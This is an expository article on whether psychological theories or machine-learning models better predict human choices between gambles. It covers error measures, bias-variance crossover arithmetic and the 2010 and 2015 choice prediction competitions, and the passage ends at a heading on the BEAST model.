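# Predicting Human Choices: How Much Data Machine Learning Needs to Overtake Psychological Theories

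## Choice problems, competing models and how predictions are scored

Research on risky choice examines how people choose between options whose payoffs depend on chance. Studies typically use choice problems, in which an experimenter describes two options, usually gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities, and a person picks one. Gambles are artificial, but they reduce a decision to a few numbers, so a researcher can write a theory of choice as a formula and check it against what people do. Psychologists and economists have proposed dozens of such formulas. Machine-learning models are a more recent alternative. They use the same numbers and learn from examples how often people choose each option.

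In one problem from *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010), 20 students at the Technion, an Israeli university, chose between 15.5 shekels for sure and a gamble that paid 18.8 shekels with probability 0.80 and 7.6 shekels otherwise. Seven of the 20 took the gamble, so the problem's choice rate is 35%. Most models in this field predict the choice rate rather than a single yes or no, because people differ from one another and one person may waver between the options.

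The question is which kind of model, fitted to the choice rates in N such problems, best predicts the rates in new ones. For most of the field's history N was small. Influential papers used a few dozen problems, and the largest dataset before the big online experiments had fewer than 300, as Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) report in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. At that size, psychological theories usually predict better than machine learning with no psychological theory built in. With thousands of problems, machine learning tends to predict better.

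### Theories of risky choice

The simplest rule is to take the option with the higher expected value, the average payoff over many repetitions:

EV = Σ pᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is a payoff and pᵢ its probability. The gamble above has an expected value of 0.80 × 18.8 + 0.20 × 7.6 = 16.56 shekels, more than the sure 15.5. Thirteen of the 20 students turned it down all the same.

Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with its utility, u(x), the worth of that payoff to the person choosing:

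EU = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

A person whose utility rises more and more slowly as payoffs grow will give up some expected value to avoid risk. With u(x) = x^0.89, which flattens only gently, the gamble has an expected utility of 12.11 and the sure amount has a utility of 11.47, so the person still prefers the gamble. The same is true under logarithmic utility, which implies much stronger risk aversion, because the gamble is then worth as much as a certain 15.69 shekels, more than the sure 15.5.

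Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, altered the formula in two places. People in their account value gains and losses, not final wealth, and they replace probabilities with decision weights:

V = Σ w(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

The value function v flattens for larger gains and for larger losses, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe it as steeper for losses than for gains. Cumulative prospect theory, the later version, applies the weights to ranked outcomes, so an outcome's weight depends on its place in the order as well as on its probability. A common weighting function is

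w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

which, for γ below 1, gives small probabilities of extreme outcomes more weight than they deserve and large ones less. Erev and colleagues fitted a version of the theory to 60 problems and obtained γ = 0.7 and, for gains, v(x) = x^0.89. With those values the 80% chance of 18.8 shekels gets a weight of 0.68, and the remaining 0.32 goes to the poor outcome, whose real probability is 0.20. The gamble's value drops to 11.17.

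| Rule | Gamble | Sure 15.5 | Higher option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 16.56 | 15.50 | Gamble |
| Expected utility, u(x) = x^0.89 | 12.11 | 11.47 | Gamble |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 11.17 | 11.47 | Sure amount |

Prospect theory predicts the majority choice here, but this problem was one of the 60 used to fit the parameters, so the agreement illustrates the theory without testing it.

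A preference between two options is not yet a choice rate. To get one, Erev and colleagues added a rule under which the probability of taking the gamble rises smoothly with its advantage:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp[(V_sure − V_gamble) × μ/D])

Here μ measures how sensitive people are to the difference in value, and D measures how far apart the payoffs of the two options are. With the fitted μ of 2.15, the model predicts a rate a little under one half for the opening problem, while the observed rate is 35%. The model has six parameters, the five of cumulative prospect theory and μ. BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which recurs throughout this literature, instead predicts choices from expected value plus the results of a few mental simulations, with no weighting function.

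### Models that learn the function from data

Peterson and colleagues treat any theory of risky choice as a function from a pair of gambles to the probability that a person picks one of them, so a theory and a machine-learning model are the same kind of object. For the opening problem, both take in 18.8, 0.80, 7.6 and 15.5 and should return something near 0.35. A theory-driven model allows a narrow family of functions, specified by a few parameters, whereas a flexible learned model allows an enormous family and needs data to narrow it.

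A decision tree splits the training problems by simple conditions, such as whether the gamble's worst payoff is negative, and then whether its best payoff has a probability above 0.9. For a new problem, it predicts the average choice rate of the training problems that meet the same conditions. A tree with enough splits can put every training problem in its own group, and it then reproduces the training data perfectly, including the random noise.

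Random forests reduce that weakness by averaging the predictions of hundreds of trees. The algorithm grows each tree on a random resample of the problems and considers only a random selection of the inputs at each split. Averaging then cancels out much of the chance error in individual trees.

Gradient boosting also combines trees, but it builds them in sequence. Each new tree, usually a small one, fits the errors left by the earlier trees, and the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs.

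A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights, often many thousands of them, in small steps that reduce the prediction error. With enough units, a network can approximate almost any smooth function, including prospect theory's formula. But before training, it contains no information that 0.80 is a probability or that people dislike losses.

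Researchers also build hybrid models, which give a learning algorithm a theory's predictions, its components or data simulated from it as a starting point.

### Testing on problems the model has not seen

A close fit to known data is weak evidence that a model will predict new data. In *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) fitted several learning models to 30 repeated two-player games and then used them to predict play in 10 others. A model with five parameters fitted the 30 games more closely than a simple reinforcement-learning model with two (an error of 0.0211 against 0.0223), but it predicted the 10 new games slightly less well (0.0284 against 0.0274).

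Held-out testing guards against this by withholding some problems until the model's parameters are final. When data are scarce, cross-validation allows every problem to be used for both fitting and testing. With 60 problems and ten folds, the researcher randomly divides the problems into ten groups of six, fits the model to nine groups, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The average of the ten errors estimates how the model would do on new problems of the same kind.

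This procedure needs no separate penalty for complexity. An unnecessary parameter lets a model fit chance patterns in the training problems, which raises its error on the test problems because those patterns do not recur there. Peterson and colleagues rely on this when they compare classical formulas with large networks, and Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, give it as a reason to judge models with different numbers of parameters by predictive accuracy.

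However, a model's score depends a good deal on what the researcher holds out. If the researcher randomly splits single responses instead of problems, the same gamble appears in both training and testing, and a model can do well by memorising it. Agassi and Plonsky also distinguish between predicting choices on new problems for "familiar" decision makers, whose other choices were used to fit the model, and for people who were not in the training data. Information about a person's habits helps only with familiar decision makers, so a model can rank differently on the two tests.

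### Measures of predictive success

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average, over test problems, of the squared difference between the predicted and observed choice rates. A prediction of 0.45 for the opening problem would contribute (0.45 − 0.35)² = 0.01. Some tables report MSE multiplied by 100. MSE depends on how well a model predicts the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Erev and colleagues illustrate this with two problems in which 75% and 100% of people take the gamble. A model that can output only 0 or 1 gets its lowest possible MSE, 0.031, by predicting 1 for both, while a model that outputs rates can reach zero.

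Preference accuracy is the share of problems in which the model predicts the majority's choice, meaning that the predicted and observed rates fall on the same side of one half. It is easy to understand but ignores the size of the majority, so a 51–49 split counts the same as a 95–5 split. Preference accuracy and MSE can rank models in opposite orders. On the 60 problems to which Erev and colleagues fitted their models, cumulative prospect theory with all-or-nothing predictions matched the majority 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the version with the smooth choice rule. Yet the smooth version had a much lower MSE, 0.012 compared with 0.093.

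An MSE of 0.012 means little by itself, because nobody can tell from the number whether it is good. The equivalent number of observations (ENO) translates it into people. A model's ENO is the number of people a researcher would have to observe in a problem before their average choice predicted the next person as well as the model does. Erev, Roth and colleagues introduced the measure for theories that enough data will always reject but that may still be useful approximations. The formula is

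ENO = S² / (MSE − S²)

where S² is the variance of individual choices within a problem, pooled over problems. MSE in this formula takes the gap between the prediction and each person's own choice, coded 0 or 1. Competitions usually score the gap between the prediction and the group's choice rate, which the 2010 article calls the mean squared distance (MSD). With n people per problem the conversion is MSE = MSD + S²(n − 1)/n, so that

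ENO = S² / (MSD − S²/n)

The 2010 article prints the fraction upside down, as 20/19 for its 20 participants, but the ENO it reports for the model below can only be obtained with 19/20.

Prospect theory with the smooth choice rule had an MSD of 0.0102 on 60 new problems, with S² = 0.1636 and n = 20. Part of that MSD is sampling error, because the average of 20 people estimates the true rate with an expected squared error of 0.1636/20 = 0.0082. Subtracting this leaves 0.0020 as the model's own error. The average of k people has an expected squared error of 0.1636/k, which falls to 0.0020 when k is about 81, so Erev and colleagues report an ENO of 80.99.

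The ENO can also be used to combine a model's prediction with data. After observing m people, the prediction should get a weight of roughly ENO/(ENO + m), which is 0.80 for this model and 20 people. As Erev, Roth and colleagues point out, the ENO depends on the data as well as the model. Where people nearly all behave alike, each observation is very informative, so even an excellent model gets a low ENO. Large ENOs are also less reliable than their decimals suggest, because for good models the denominator is a small difference between two similar numbers. Had the MSD been 0.0092 instead of 0.0102, the ENO would have been about 160.

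Completeness puts a model on a scale between a naive prediction and the best achievable one. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define it as

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

where each E is an expected prediction error. Their data on risk came from 179 students in Zurich who stated, for each of 50 two-outcome lotteries, the smallest certain payment they would prefer to it. The naive rule, which predicts the lottery's expected value, had a squared error of 103.81. Expected utility reached 99.67 and cumulative prospect theory 67.38. For the best achievable error they used a lookup table that predicts, for each lottery, the average answer other people gave to that same lottery, and it reached 65.58. Prospect theory thus closed 95% of the gap and expected utility 11%. An error of 67.38 looks poor until one sees that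 nearly all of it reflects disagreement between people, which no prediction from payoffs and probabilities alone can remove.

That 95% does not settle whether theories or learned models predict choices better, because it covers only 50 lotteries. Fudenberg and colleagues divided the responses at random, not the lotteries, so the training and test data covered the same 50, and a lookup table cannot predict choices for lotteries outside it. Their result shows that prospect theory misses little in those lotteries, but not how well it would predict choices in thousands of more varied ones. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) similarly cautions that machine learning might still beat a near-complete theory with more data.

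A theory can also score high on completeness just because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a theory fits artificial data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that accounts for a theory's predictions across its range of parameter values, so a theory that predicts well only at its best-fitting values scores lower.

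### Three meanings of "more data"

A dataset of choices can grow in three directions, and a single total hides which one it took.

Each additional problem is a new pair of options. A model can learn how choice rates change with payoffs and probabilities only by training on more problems. Unless otherwise stated, "dataset size" means the number of problems.

More people per problem makes each choice rate more precise. An observed rate of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.11 with 20 people and about 0.03 with 200. But if the total number of choices is fixed, more people per problem also means fewer problems. For example, 12,000 single choices can cover 600 problems with 20 people each or 60 problems with 200. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) gives the need for many participants per problem to get stable rates as one reason the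 competition datasets of 2015 and 2018 stayed small.

Collecting more choices per person means repeating gambles. People do not always answer the same gamble the same way, as *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior* stresses, so repeated answers can show how much one person's choices vary. But if people see the outcome of each choice, repetition also changes their behaviour. Erev and colleagues presented the opening problem to other students as two unmarked buttons. The students pressed a button 100 times and saw the payoff after each press, and the share of risky choices was 52% instead of 35%.

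That repeated condition produced 120,000 choices across 60 problems. The online dataset choices13k, which Bourgin and colleagues published in 2019, has about twice as many choices and more than 200 times as many problems.

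## Why flexible models should lose on small datasets and win on large ones

Moving from 60 problems to 13,000 should change which kind of model predicts best, for mostly statistical reasons. A theory of risky choice makes some wrong predictions however many problems researchers fit it to. A neural network makes more wrong predictions when trained on few problems, but most of these errors come from the lack of examples, so training on more problems removes them.

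### Where prediction error comes from

Let n be the number of training problems and k the number of people observed in each problem. Let r be a problem's true choice rate, the share of the whole population that would take the gamble. A researcher sees only y, the rate among k people. A trained model predicts f, and f depends on which n problems happened to be in the training set. Write f̄ for the average of f over all the training sets the researcher might have drawn. The expected squared error on new problems then splits into three parts:

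E(y − f)² = E(y − r)² + E(r − f̄)² + E(f̄ − f)²

The cross terms vanish because the sampling error in the test problems is independent of the training data and because f − f̄ averages to zero.

The first part of the expected squared error is the noise floor, the error that even a perfect model would have because a sample of k people never represents the population exactly. The second is the squared bias, the squared error of the model's average prediction across training sets. The third is the variance, how much the model's predictions vary when it is trained on different problems.

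The prediction errors of psychological theories come mostly from bias. Cumulative prospect theory values each gamble separately, so it cannot reproduce a habit of comparing the two gambles' payoffs with each other, however many problems it is fitted to. With neural networks, the main source of error is variance. If a researcher trains one network on 60 problems and a second on a different 60, the two may make very different predictions for a new gamble, whereas two fits of a six-parameter formula will nearly agree.

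Variance shrinks as n grows. In ordinary linear regression with d coefficients it is about dσ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance of each observed rate. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review theoretical results of the same form for other learners, whose excess error falls roughly as d/n or d/2n (measured by cross-entropy, a score for predicted probabilities). A convenient approximation is therefore

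expected error = floor + b + v/n

where b is the error that would remain with unlimited training data and v reflects how much the model has to learn from the data.

### The crossover point

Two models tested on the same problems share the same floor, so it cancels when their errors are set equal. What remains gives the crossover point, the number of training problems at which the learned model's error falls below the theory's:

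n* = (v_flexible − v_theory) / (b_theory − b_flexible)

The numerator is the flexible model's extra appetite for data and the denominator is the theory's extra bias.

In an invented example, a theory has b = 0.004 and v = 0.1, and a network has b = 0.001 and v = 3.1, so the crossover point is 3.0/0.003 = 1,000 problems. These values of v are plausible, since linear models with 10 and 310 coefficients would have them if each observed rate had a noise variance of 0.01.

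A third model, a hybrid, has the network's low bias, b = 0.001, but v = 0.3, because it starts from the theory's predictions and has to learn only the corrections. It passes the theory at 0.2/0.003, or about 67 problems. The table gives the errors of all three models without the noise floor.

| Training problems | Theory | Network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0045 | 0.0165 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | 0.0013 |
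| 5,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0016 | 0.0011 |

The theory's error is close to its minimum by 200 problems. The next 4,800 problems lower it by only 0.0005, but they lower the network's error by 0.0149. The hybrid's lead over the network is 2.8/n, which shrinks from 0.014 at 200 problems to 0.00056 at 5,000. The v of 0.3 is invented, so how much data real hybrids save has to be measured.

The formula also shows that the crossover point depends on how good the theory is. Halving the theory's bias to 0.002 would raise the number of problems the network needs from 1,000 to 3,000.

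### The noise floor and the number of people

The noise floor is the sampling error already subtracted in the ENO calculation. When each of k people chooses once, it equals s²/k, where s² is the variance of individual choices. With s² = 0.16, close to the value in the 2010 competition, the floor is 0.01 for 16 people and 0.0016 for 100.

When each person chooses m times, s² becomes the variance between people's average choices. If person i takes the gamble with probability pᵢ each time, independently, then

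s² = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/m

For example, suppose half the population takes a gamble 20% of the time and the other half takes it 80% of the time. The first term is then 0.09 and the second is 0.16/m. With 16 people, the floor is 0.0156 if each person chooses once and 0.0076 if each chooses five times. More repetitions can't bring it below 0.0056 without more people, because the remaining error comes from which people the researcher happened to recruit.

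A high error floor makes good and mediocre models look alike. At 200 training problems, the hybrid in the table has 44% less error than the theory. With 16 people per test problem, the measured errors would be about 0.0125 for the hybrid and 0.0145 for the theory, a difference of only 14%.

Chance makes matters worse. The sampling error in the choice rates gives the difference between two models' measured errors a standard error of about

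2δs / √(kM)

where M is the number of test problems and δ is the typical distance between the two models' predictions. Take δ = 0.08, s = 0.4, 16 people and 60 test problems. The standard error is then 0.0021, slightly more than the true difference of 0.0020, and the worse model would come out ahead about one time in six. With 100 people per problem the standard error falls to 0.0008.

Testing on 375 problems with 16 people each also takes 6,000 choices and gives the same 0.0008. It has a further advantage because models differ in which problems happen to suit them, and only testing on more problems averages that out. Bourgin and colleagues showed how much this can matter by drawing 100 random samples of 210 problems, the size of the 2018 competition dataset, from choices13k. The measured error of BEAST varied widely across these samples but was much more stable across samples of about 6,500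 problems.

Much the same holds for training on a fixed budget. Part of a network's estimation error comes from noisy choice rates and part from gaps between the training problems, where the network would have to guess even if it knew every training rate exactly. As a rough approximation,

v/n = a/n + c/(nk)

The product nk is the total number of choices, so a fixed budget fixes the second term, and only the first depends on how the researcher divides the choices. Suppose a = 1.5 and c = 25.6, which gives the network's v of 3.1 at 16 people per problem. A budget of 16,000 choices then buys the following estimation errors:

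| Problems | People per problem | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 100 | 0.0110 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.0031 |
| 8,000 | 2 | 0.0018 |

At least for a flexible model, it is better to collect many problems with few people each. The drawback is that with two people per problem, the best possible score is a floor of 0.08, and researchers must estimate that floor accurately to know how close a model is to it. Bourgin and colleagues chose an average of 16 people per problem for choices13k.

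### Crossing curves in machine learning

A learning curve plots a model's error on unseen cases against the amount of training data. Machine-learning researchers had found that two models' curves can cross long before anyone trained a neural network on thousands of gambles.

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares two ways of sorting cases into two classes. Naive Bayes estimates how common each feature is within each class and assumes that the features are independent within a class. Logistic regression instead fits the weights that best separate the classes. Like a theory, naive Bayes relies on a strong assumption that is usually false.

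Their theoretical argument is that, with unlimited data, logistic regression fitted to minimise classification errors reaches the best possible linear rule. It therefore does at least as well as naive Bayes, whose rule is also linear in the cases they analysed. But with d features, logistic regression may need on the order of d examples to get close to that optimum, while naive Bayes can need only on the order of log d, because it estimates each feature's frequency separately by counting. The chance that any one estimate is badly off falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a modest increase in examples keeps all the estimates accurate even when the number of features doubles. This result requires most cases to lie well away from the boundary between classes, which tends to be true when many features carry information about the class.

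Ng and Jordan then tested naive Bayes and logistic regression on 15 datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each, and reported that the results fit their predictions well. Viering and Loog counted 7 datasets in which the curves crossed. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, point out that six of the datasets did not show the expected late advantage for logistic regression. Ng and Jordan attributed such cases mainly to the datasets being small, which is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for any curves that have not yet crossed. When Xue and Titterington repeated the eight experiments with continuous features, they found the two regimes, but the pattern was less consistent once they replaced naive Bayes with a method that allows features to be correlated. They concluded that the result may not extend to all pairs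 of this kind.

*Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) reports a larger comparison that is closer to the contest between theories and flexible models. It tested logistic regression as the simple model and decision trees as the flexible one on 36 real datasets, with training sets of up to 1.2 million examples. The learning curves crossed in 15 datasets, one method led throughout in 14, and the rest were ties or mixed.

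In 11 of the 15 crossings, the tree started behind logistic regression and finished ahead, as the bias-variance argument predicts. In the other four, logistic regression was no better at first but did better later. So the argument describes a tendency, even for two methods where it should work well.

Which model won depended largely on the amount of noise. When the best model could separate the classes well, trees were more accurate on the largest training sets in 19 of 21 datasets. When the classes overlapped heavily, logistic regression won on six datasets, lost on two and tied on two, which Perlich and colleagues attribute to trees fitting noise as if it were signal. In the formula, noise raises v, especially for the most flexible model. One of the two losses was on a patent dataset, the largest of the 36, where the tree overtook logistic regression only after more than 100,000 examples.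 Human choice rates measured on a handful of people are also noisy, so crossovers should come late there too.

Perlich and colleagues also calculated how much a researcher could change the result by choosing the training sizes. With sizes that favoured trees, trees won on 22 datasets, tied on 13 and lost on 1. With sizes that favoured logistic regression, trees won on 8, tied on 14 and lost on 14. In an earlier comparison by other researchers, logistic regression ranked above trees on average, but the training sets averaged only about 900 examples.

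The researchers also tested a hybrid on a dataset of Californian house prices, giving the tree the logistic regression's predicted probability as an extra input. The hybrid generally performed about as well as the better model at each training size. Near the size where the two models performed equally well, it clearly beat both.

### Simulated choosers with 10 to 100 choices

Crossing curves between trees and regressions do not show which model suits small sets of choices. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, studied that question using simulated people with known decision rules. Each simulated person repeatedly chose between two options described by four attributes, such as price or quality. None of the options were gambles. The researchers trained four models on 10 to 100 of these choices, tested them on 1,500 new ones,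 and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

They used five decision rules. Two add up weighted attributes, one directly and one after compressing large values. Under the third, the person prefers the option closer to an ideal point. The fourth, the lexicographic semiorder, compares the options on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if the difference is too small to notice. The last is an accumulator model, in which the weight on an attribute depends on how much the options differ on it.

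No model was best under every rule. A generalised additive model, which sums a smooth curve for each attribute, was best for both weighted-sum rules and for the semiorder. A Gaussian process, which assumes only that similar options get similar values, was best for the ideal-point and accumulator rules. More data helped in nearly every case, though by very different amounts. Going from 10 to 100 choices improved the Gaussian process's score by 62% under the semiorder and by 6% under the ideal-point rule. So v depends on the rule behind the choices as well as on the model, and a crossover point measured in one population or task may not hold in another.

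The rankings themselves deserve less weight because they average over all ten training sizes, so they do not show where the curves cross, and the study reports no significance tests. Cao and colleagues scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which normally penalises extra parameters, but they set the parameter count to the number of attributes, so all four models got the same penalty.

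A plain logit model has the same linear form as the first rule and should have done very well on it, yet it lost to the additive model. The choice formula may explain this. As printed, it multiplies the exponential of the utility difference by 10, so a simulated person would pick the left of two equally good options 91% of the time. The study's logit has no term for a preference for one side, so if the simulations followed the printed formula, it was the wrong model even for the linear rule.

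The order changed on real choices. Cao and colleagues used data from 822 people who had each made 16 choices between energy policies. They trained a separate model for each person on ten choices and tested it on the other six. The neural network scored best, just ahead of the Gaussian process, and the additive model came last. The logit often predicted five or six of the six choices correctly, but for 78% of people it predicted at least one probability of exactly 0 or 1, which left its score undefined. A model with few parameters can still overfit ten choices if the size of its coefficients isn't limited.

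### Where the argument can fail

The crossover formula assumes that the theory has more bias than the network. If the theory is nearly right, the denominator is close to zero and the crossover may require more data than anyone will collect. In the invented example, a theory with b = 0.0011 would stay ahead until 30,000 problems. Perlich and colleagues tested the extreme case on simulated data for which logistic regression was the correct model, and the trees never beat it.

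A theory's bias also depends on which problems are in the dataset. Prospect theory was 95% complete on the 50 Zurich lotteries, so a flexible model can improve on it only slightly there. Adding unusual problems to a dataset may increase the theory's bias and so cause a crossover that adding more problems of the same kind would not.

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* that a small dataset produced by a complex process may be better explained by a simpler model than by the model that generated it. A theory's lead on 60 problems is therefore weak evidence that it describes how people choose.

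The assumption that estimation error falls as 1/n is shakier. It has to break down for very small n. At ten problems the formula gives the invented network an error of 0.311, while predicting one half every time never gives an error above 0.25. For larger n, many measured curves fall more slowly than 1/n. Viering and Loog cite a study of translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition in which deep networks' error fell as a power of the training size, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Halving the error that data can remove takes twice the data under 1/n, but about seven times as much with an exponent of −0.35.

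This makes extrapolation from small datasets risky. Suppose a researcher observes the invented network only at 200 problems, where its estimation error is 0.0155. The network overtakes the theory at 1,000 problems if that error falls as 1/n, but at about 22,000 if it falls with an exponent of −0.35. The researcher can't tell from one point on the curve which exponent is right. The exponents for language and images may not apply to gambles, which have only a dozen or so inputs, so the rate has to be measured on choice data.

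Some learning curves do not fall steadily. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured curves for a wide range of methods on 72 classification datasets. About 14% of the curves either got significantly worse at some point as data increased or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. The share was 27.9% for simple neural networks but only 3.0% for random forests and 1.9% for gradient boosting. Putting the inputs on a common scale removed most of the networks' irregularities, and careful tuning might remove more, since the study used default settings throughout. Tuning also matters for the crossover because, as Viering and Loog note, the best settings for a network change with the amount of data. A researcher who picks them once on a large dataset will make the network look worse than necessary on a small one.

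The variance of very large networks does not follow from their number of weights. In many experiments, as a model gets more flexible, its test error falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. The classical account predicts only the first fall and the rise. A model past the peak can reproduce its noisy training data exactly and still predict new cases well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes conditions under which mathematicians have proved this for linear regression with more coefficients than examples.

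*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that the effect also occurs in linear models and random forests, and attributes it to a preference for simple solutions among the many that fit the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that the effect does not contradict classical learning theory. The three-part split of the error also still holds, since it is an identity, but a model with many weights does not necessarily have a large v. On choices13k, the best conventional network that Bourgin and colleagues trained had around 100,000 weights, roughly ten for every training problem, and it still predicted unseen problems better than a random forest.

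That result required about 10,000 training problems. When Thomas and colleagues trained networks on the 2015 competition data alone, the networks overfitted and did not generalise to any other dataset. So far, making flexible models larger has not made up for having too few choice problems.

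## The 2010 and 2015 choice prediction competitions

Entrants in the choice prediction competitions had 60 problems to learn from in 2010 and 90 in 2015. Datasets of that size should favour theories over flexible models, and in both competitions the best predictions came from models that included a psychological account of choice, though a logistic regression won one track in 2010. After the 2015 competition, a random forest matched the best theory once researchers gave it inputs taken from that theory.

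### How a competition works

The organisers define a space of choice problems and write an algorithm that draws problems from it at random. They run an experiment on one set of problems, publish the choice rates along with some baseline models, and invite other researchers to do better. Each entrant submits a program, with its parameters already fixed, that predicts the choice rate from a problem's payoffs and probabilities. The organisers then test the programs against different students' choices on new problems from the same space. The program with the lowest mean squared error wins, and its creators become co-authors of the article about the competition.

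This procedure makes it impossible to adjust a model to the test data. The 2010 organisers ran the second experiment in May 2008 but did not look at the results until September, the day after entries closed. The procedure also reduces a publication bias, because researchers are more likely to finish a paper when their favourite model does well. Alvin Roth, one of the 2010 organisers, suggested that researchers who publish choice models should print a toll-free telephone number, since readers could not tell when a model applied or what it predicted. A program that has to return a number for any problem in the space avoids this difficulty, because readers can run it to get the prediction.

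### The 2010 competition

Every problem in the 2010 competition offered a choice between a sure payoff and a gamble with two outcomes. Erev and colleagues drew 60 problems for fitting and another 60 for testing, and used the same problems in three tracks. In the description track, students read the payoffs and probabilities and chose once. In the sampling track, students drew as often as they liked from two unmarked decks of virtual cards before making one choice that counted. In the repeated track, students learned from the payoffs of 100 button presses. Twenty students faced each problem in each track.

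Fourteen teams submitted 23 models. The table compares the winners' equivalent number of observations (ENO) with that of the best baseline the organisers had published.

| Track | Winning entry | ENO | Organisers' best baseline | ENO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Logistic regression | 56.4 | Prospect theory with a smooth choice rule | 81.0 |
| Sampling | Average of four psychological choice rules | 25.9 | Choice by the average of a small sample | 15.2 |
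| Repeated | Memory model from the ACT-R theory of cognition | 32.5 | Choice from a few remembered payoffs | 47.2 |

The logistic regression, by Ernan Haruvy, was the only purely statistical winner. It predicts the choice rate from a weighted sum of the three payoffs, the probability of the high payoff, the gamble's expected value, and an indicator of whether that expected value exceeds the sure payoff. It has only seven coefficients, so it is not very flexible, and two of its inputs come from expected value theory, the oldest theory of choice. Its reported ENO does not match its reported error of 0.0126, which would give an ENO of about 37. On either figure, it predicted more accurately than the other entries but less accurately than prospect theory. None of the neural networks submitted finished in the top three of any track.

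The description track also shows how easily a model can overfit 60 problems. Prospect theory had an error of 0.0116 on the problems used for fitting and 0.0102 on the new ones. The regression fitted better, at 0.0099, but predicted worse. The third-placed entry, a more elaborate version of prospect theory with nine parameters, had the closest fit, at 0.0088, but a much larger prediction error, at 0.0165. Its fitting error was below the noise floor, which was about 0.0093 with 20 students per problem, so it had probably fitted some of the sampling noise.

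A model that did well in one track could do very badly in another. In one problem, students chose between 7 shekels for sure and a gamble that paid 16.5 with probability 0.01 and 6.9 otherwise. They took the gamble 85% of the time when they read a description of it, 25% after sampling, and 18% in the repeated track. People seem to give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience. Prospect theory assumes that people give rare events too much weight, and its ENO fell from 81 in the description track to 2.3 in the sampling track and 2.2 in the repeated track, where predicting one half for every problem scored 5.4 and 6.8, respectively.

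### The problems in CPC15

The 2010 results gave researchers a different model for each way of learning about a gamble, but did not show how to predict the choices of people who have both a description and some experience. For the 2015 competition, CPC15, Erev, Ert and colleagues combined the two in a single 11-dimensional space of problems, described in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*.

Six of the dimensions are the high payoff, the low payoff and the probability of the high payoff for each of two options, A and B. Option B's high payoff can itself be a lottery, and two more dimensions set that lottery's number of outcomes and shape. The other three are the correlation between the two options' payoffs, whether the experimenter hides option B's probabilities (ambiguity), and whether people receive feedback.

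The organisers chose these dimensions so that the space would contain 14 known anomalies, patterns of choice that depart from maximising expected value. The table lists each anomaly with the share of students who chose the second option in the organisers' own experiment. For the last four, the share is an average over choices made with feedback.

| Anomaly | Problems and choice rates |
|---|---|
| Certainty effect (Allais paradox) | 3 for sure or an 80% chance of 4: 42%. A 25% chance of 3 or a 20% chance of 4: 61% |
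| Reflection effect | 1 for sure or a 50% chance of 2: 35%. The same with losses: 58% |
| Overweighting of rare events | 2 for sure or a 1% chance of 101, otherwise 1: 55% |
| Loss aversion | 0 for sure or an even chance of winning or losing 50: 34% |
| Risk aversion in the St. Petersburg game | 9 for sure or a coin-tossing game worth 9 on average: 36% |
| Ambiguity aversion (Ellsberg paradox) | A 50% chance of 10 or an unknown chance of 10: 37% |
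| No loss aversion at low stakes | 0 for sure or an even chance of winning or losing 1: 49% |
| Break-even effect | Lose 1 or a 50% chance of losing 2: 58%. The same with 1 more lost in every case: 48% |
| Get-something effect | 1 for sure or a 50% chance of 2: 35%. The same with 1 added to every payoff: 41% |
| Splitting effect | 16 for sure or a 40% chance of 50, otherwise 1: 49.9%. The same with the 50 split into 44, 48 and 50: 50.4% |
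| Underweighting of rare events | 1 for sure or a 5% chance of 20: 33% |
| Reversed reflection | 3 for sure or an 80% chance of 4: 60%. The same with losses: 40% |
| Payoff variability effect | 2 for sure or 3 for sure: 99%. 6 on one side of a coin or 9 on the other: 85% |
| Correlation effect | 6 on one side of a coin or 9 on the other: 85%. 6 or 8 on the same side: 97% |

The organisers used a lenient standard, counting an anomaly as replicated if the rates differed in the expected direction. The splitting effect counted as replicated with a difference of half a percentage point, and the 55% rate for rare events was not significantly above 50%. Most effects were smaller than in the original studies.

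Each student made 25 choices in every problem, in five blocks of five. In the first block, they had only the description. From the sixth choice on, the screen showed after each choice what both options had paid. A model had to predict the choice rate in all five blocks in advance.

CPC15 has 150 problems. The organisers picked 30 to reproduce the anomalies and drew 60 more at random, which gave entrants 90 training problems. Another 60 random problems formed the test set. Across the three experiments, 446 students took part, and each faced 30 problems. The training data contain 450 choice rates, five per problem, but the five rates concern the same pair of options, so the training set's size is 90.

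### How BEAST predicts a choice

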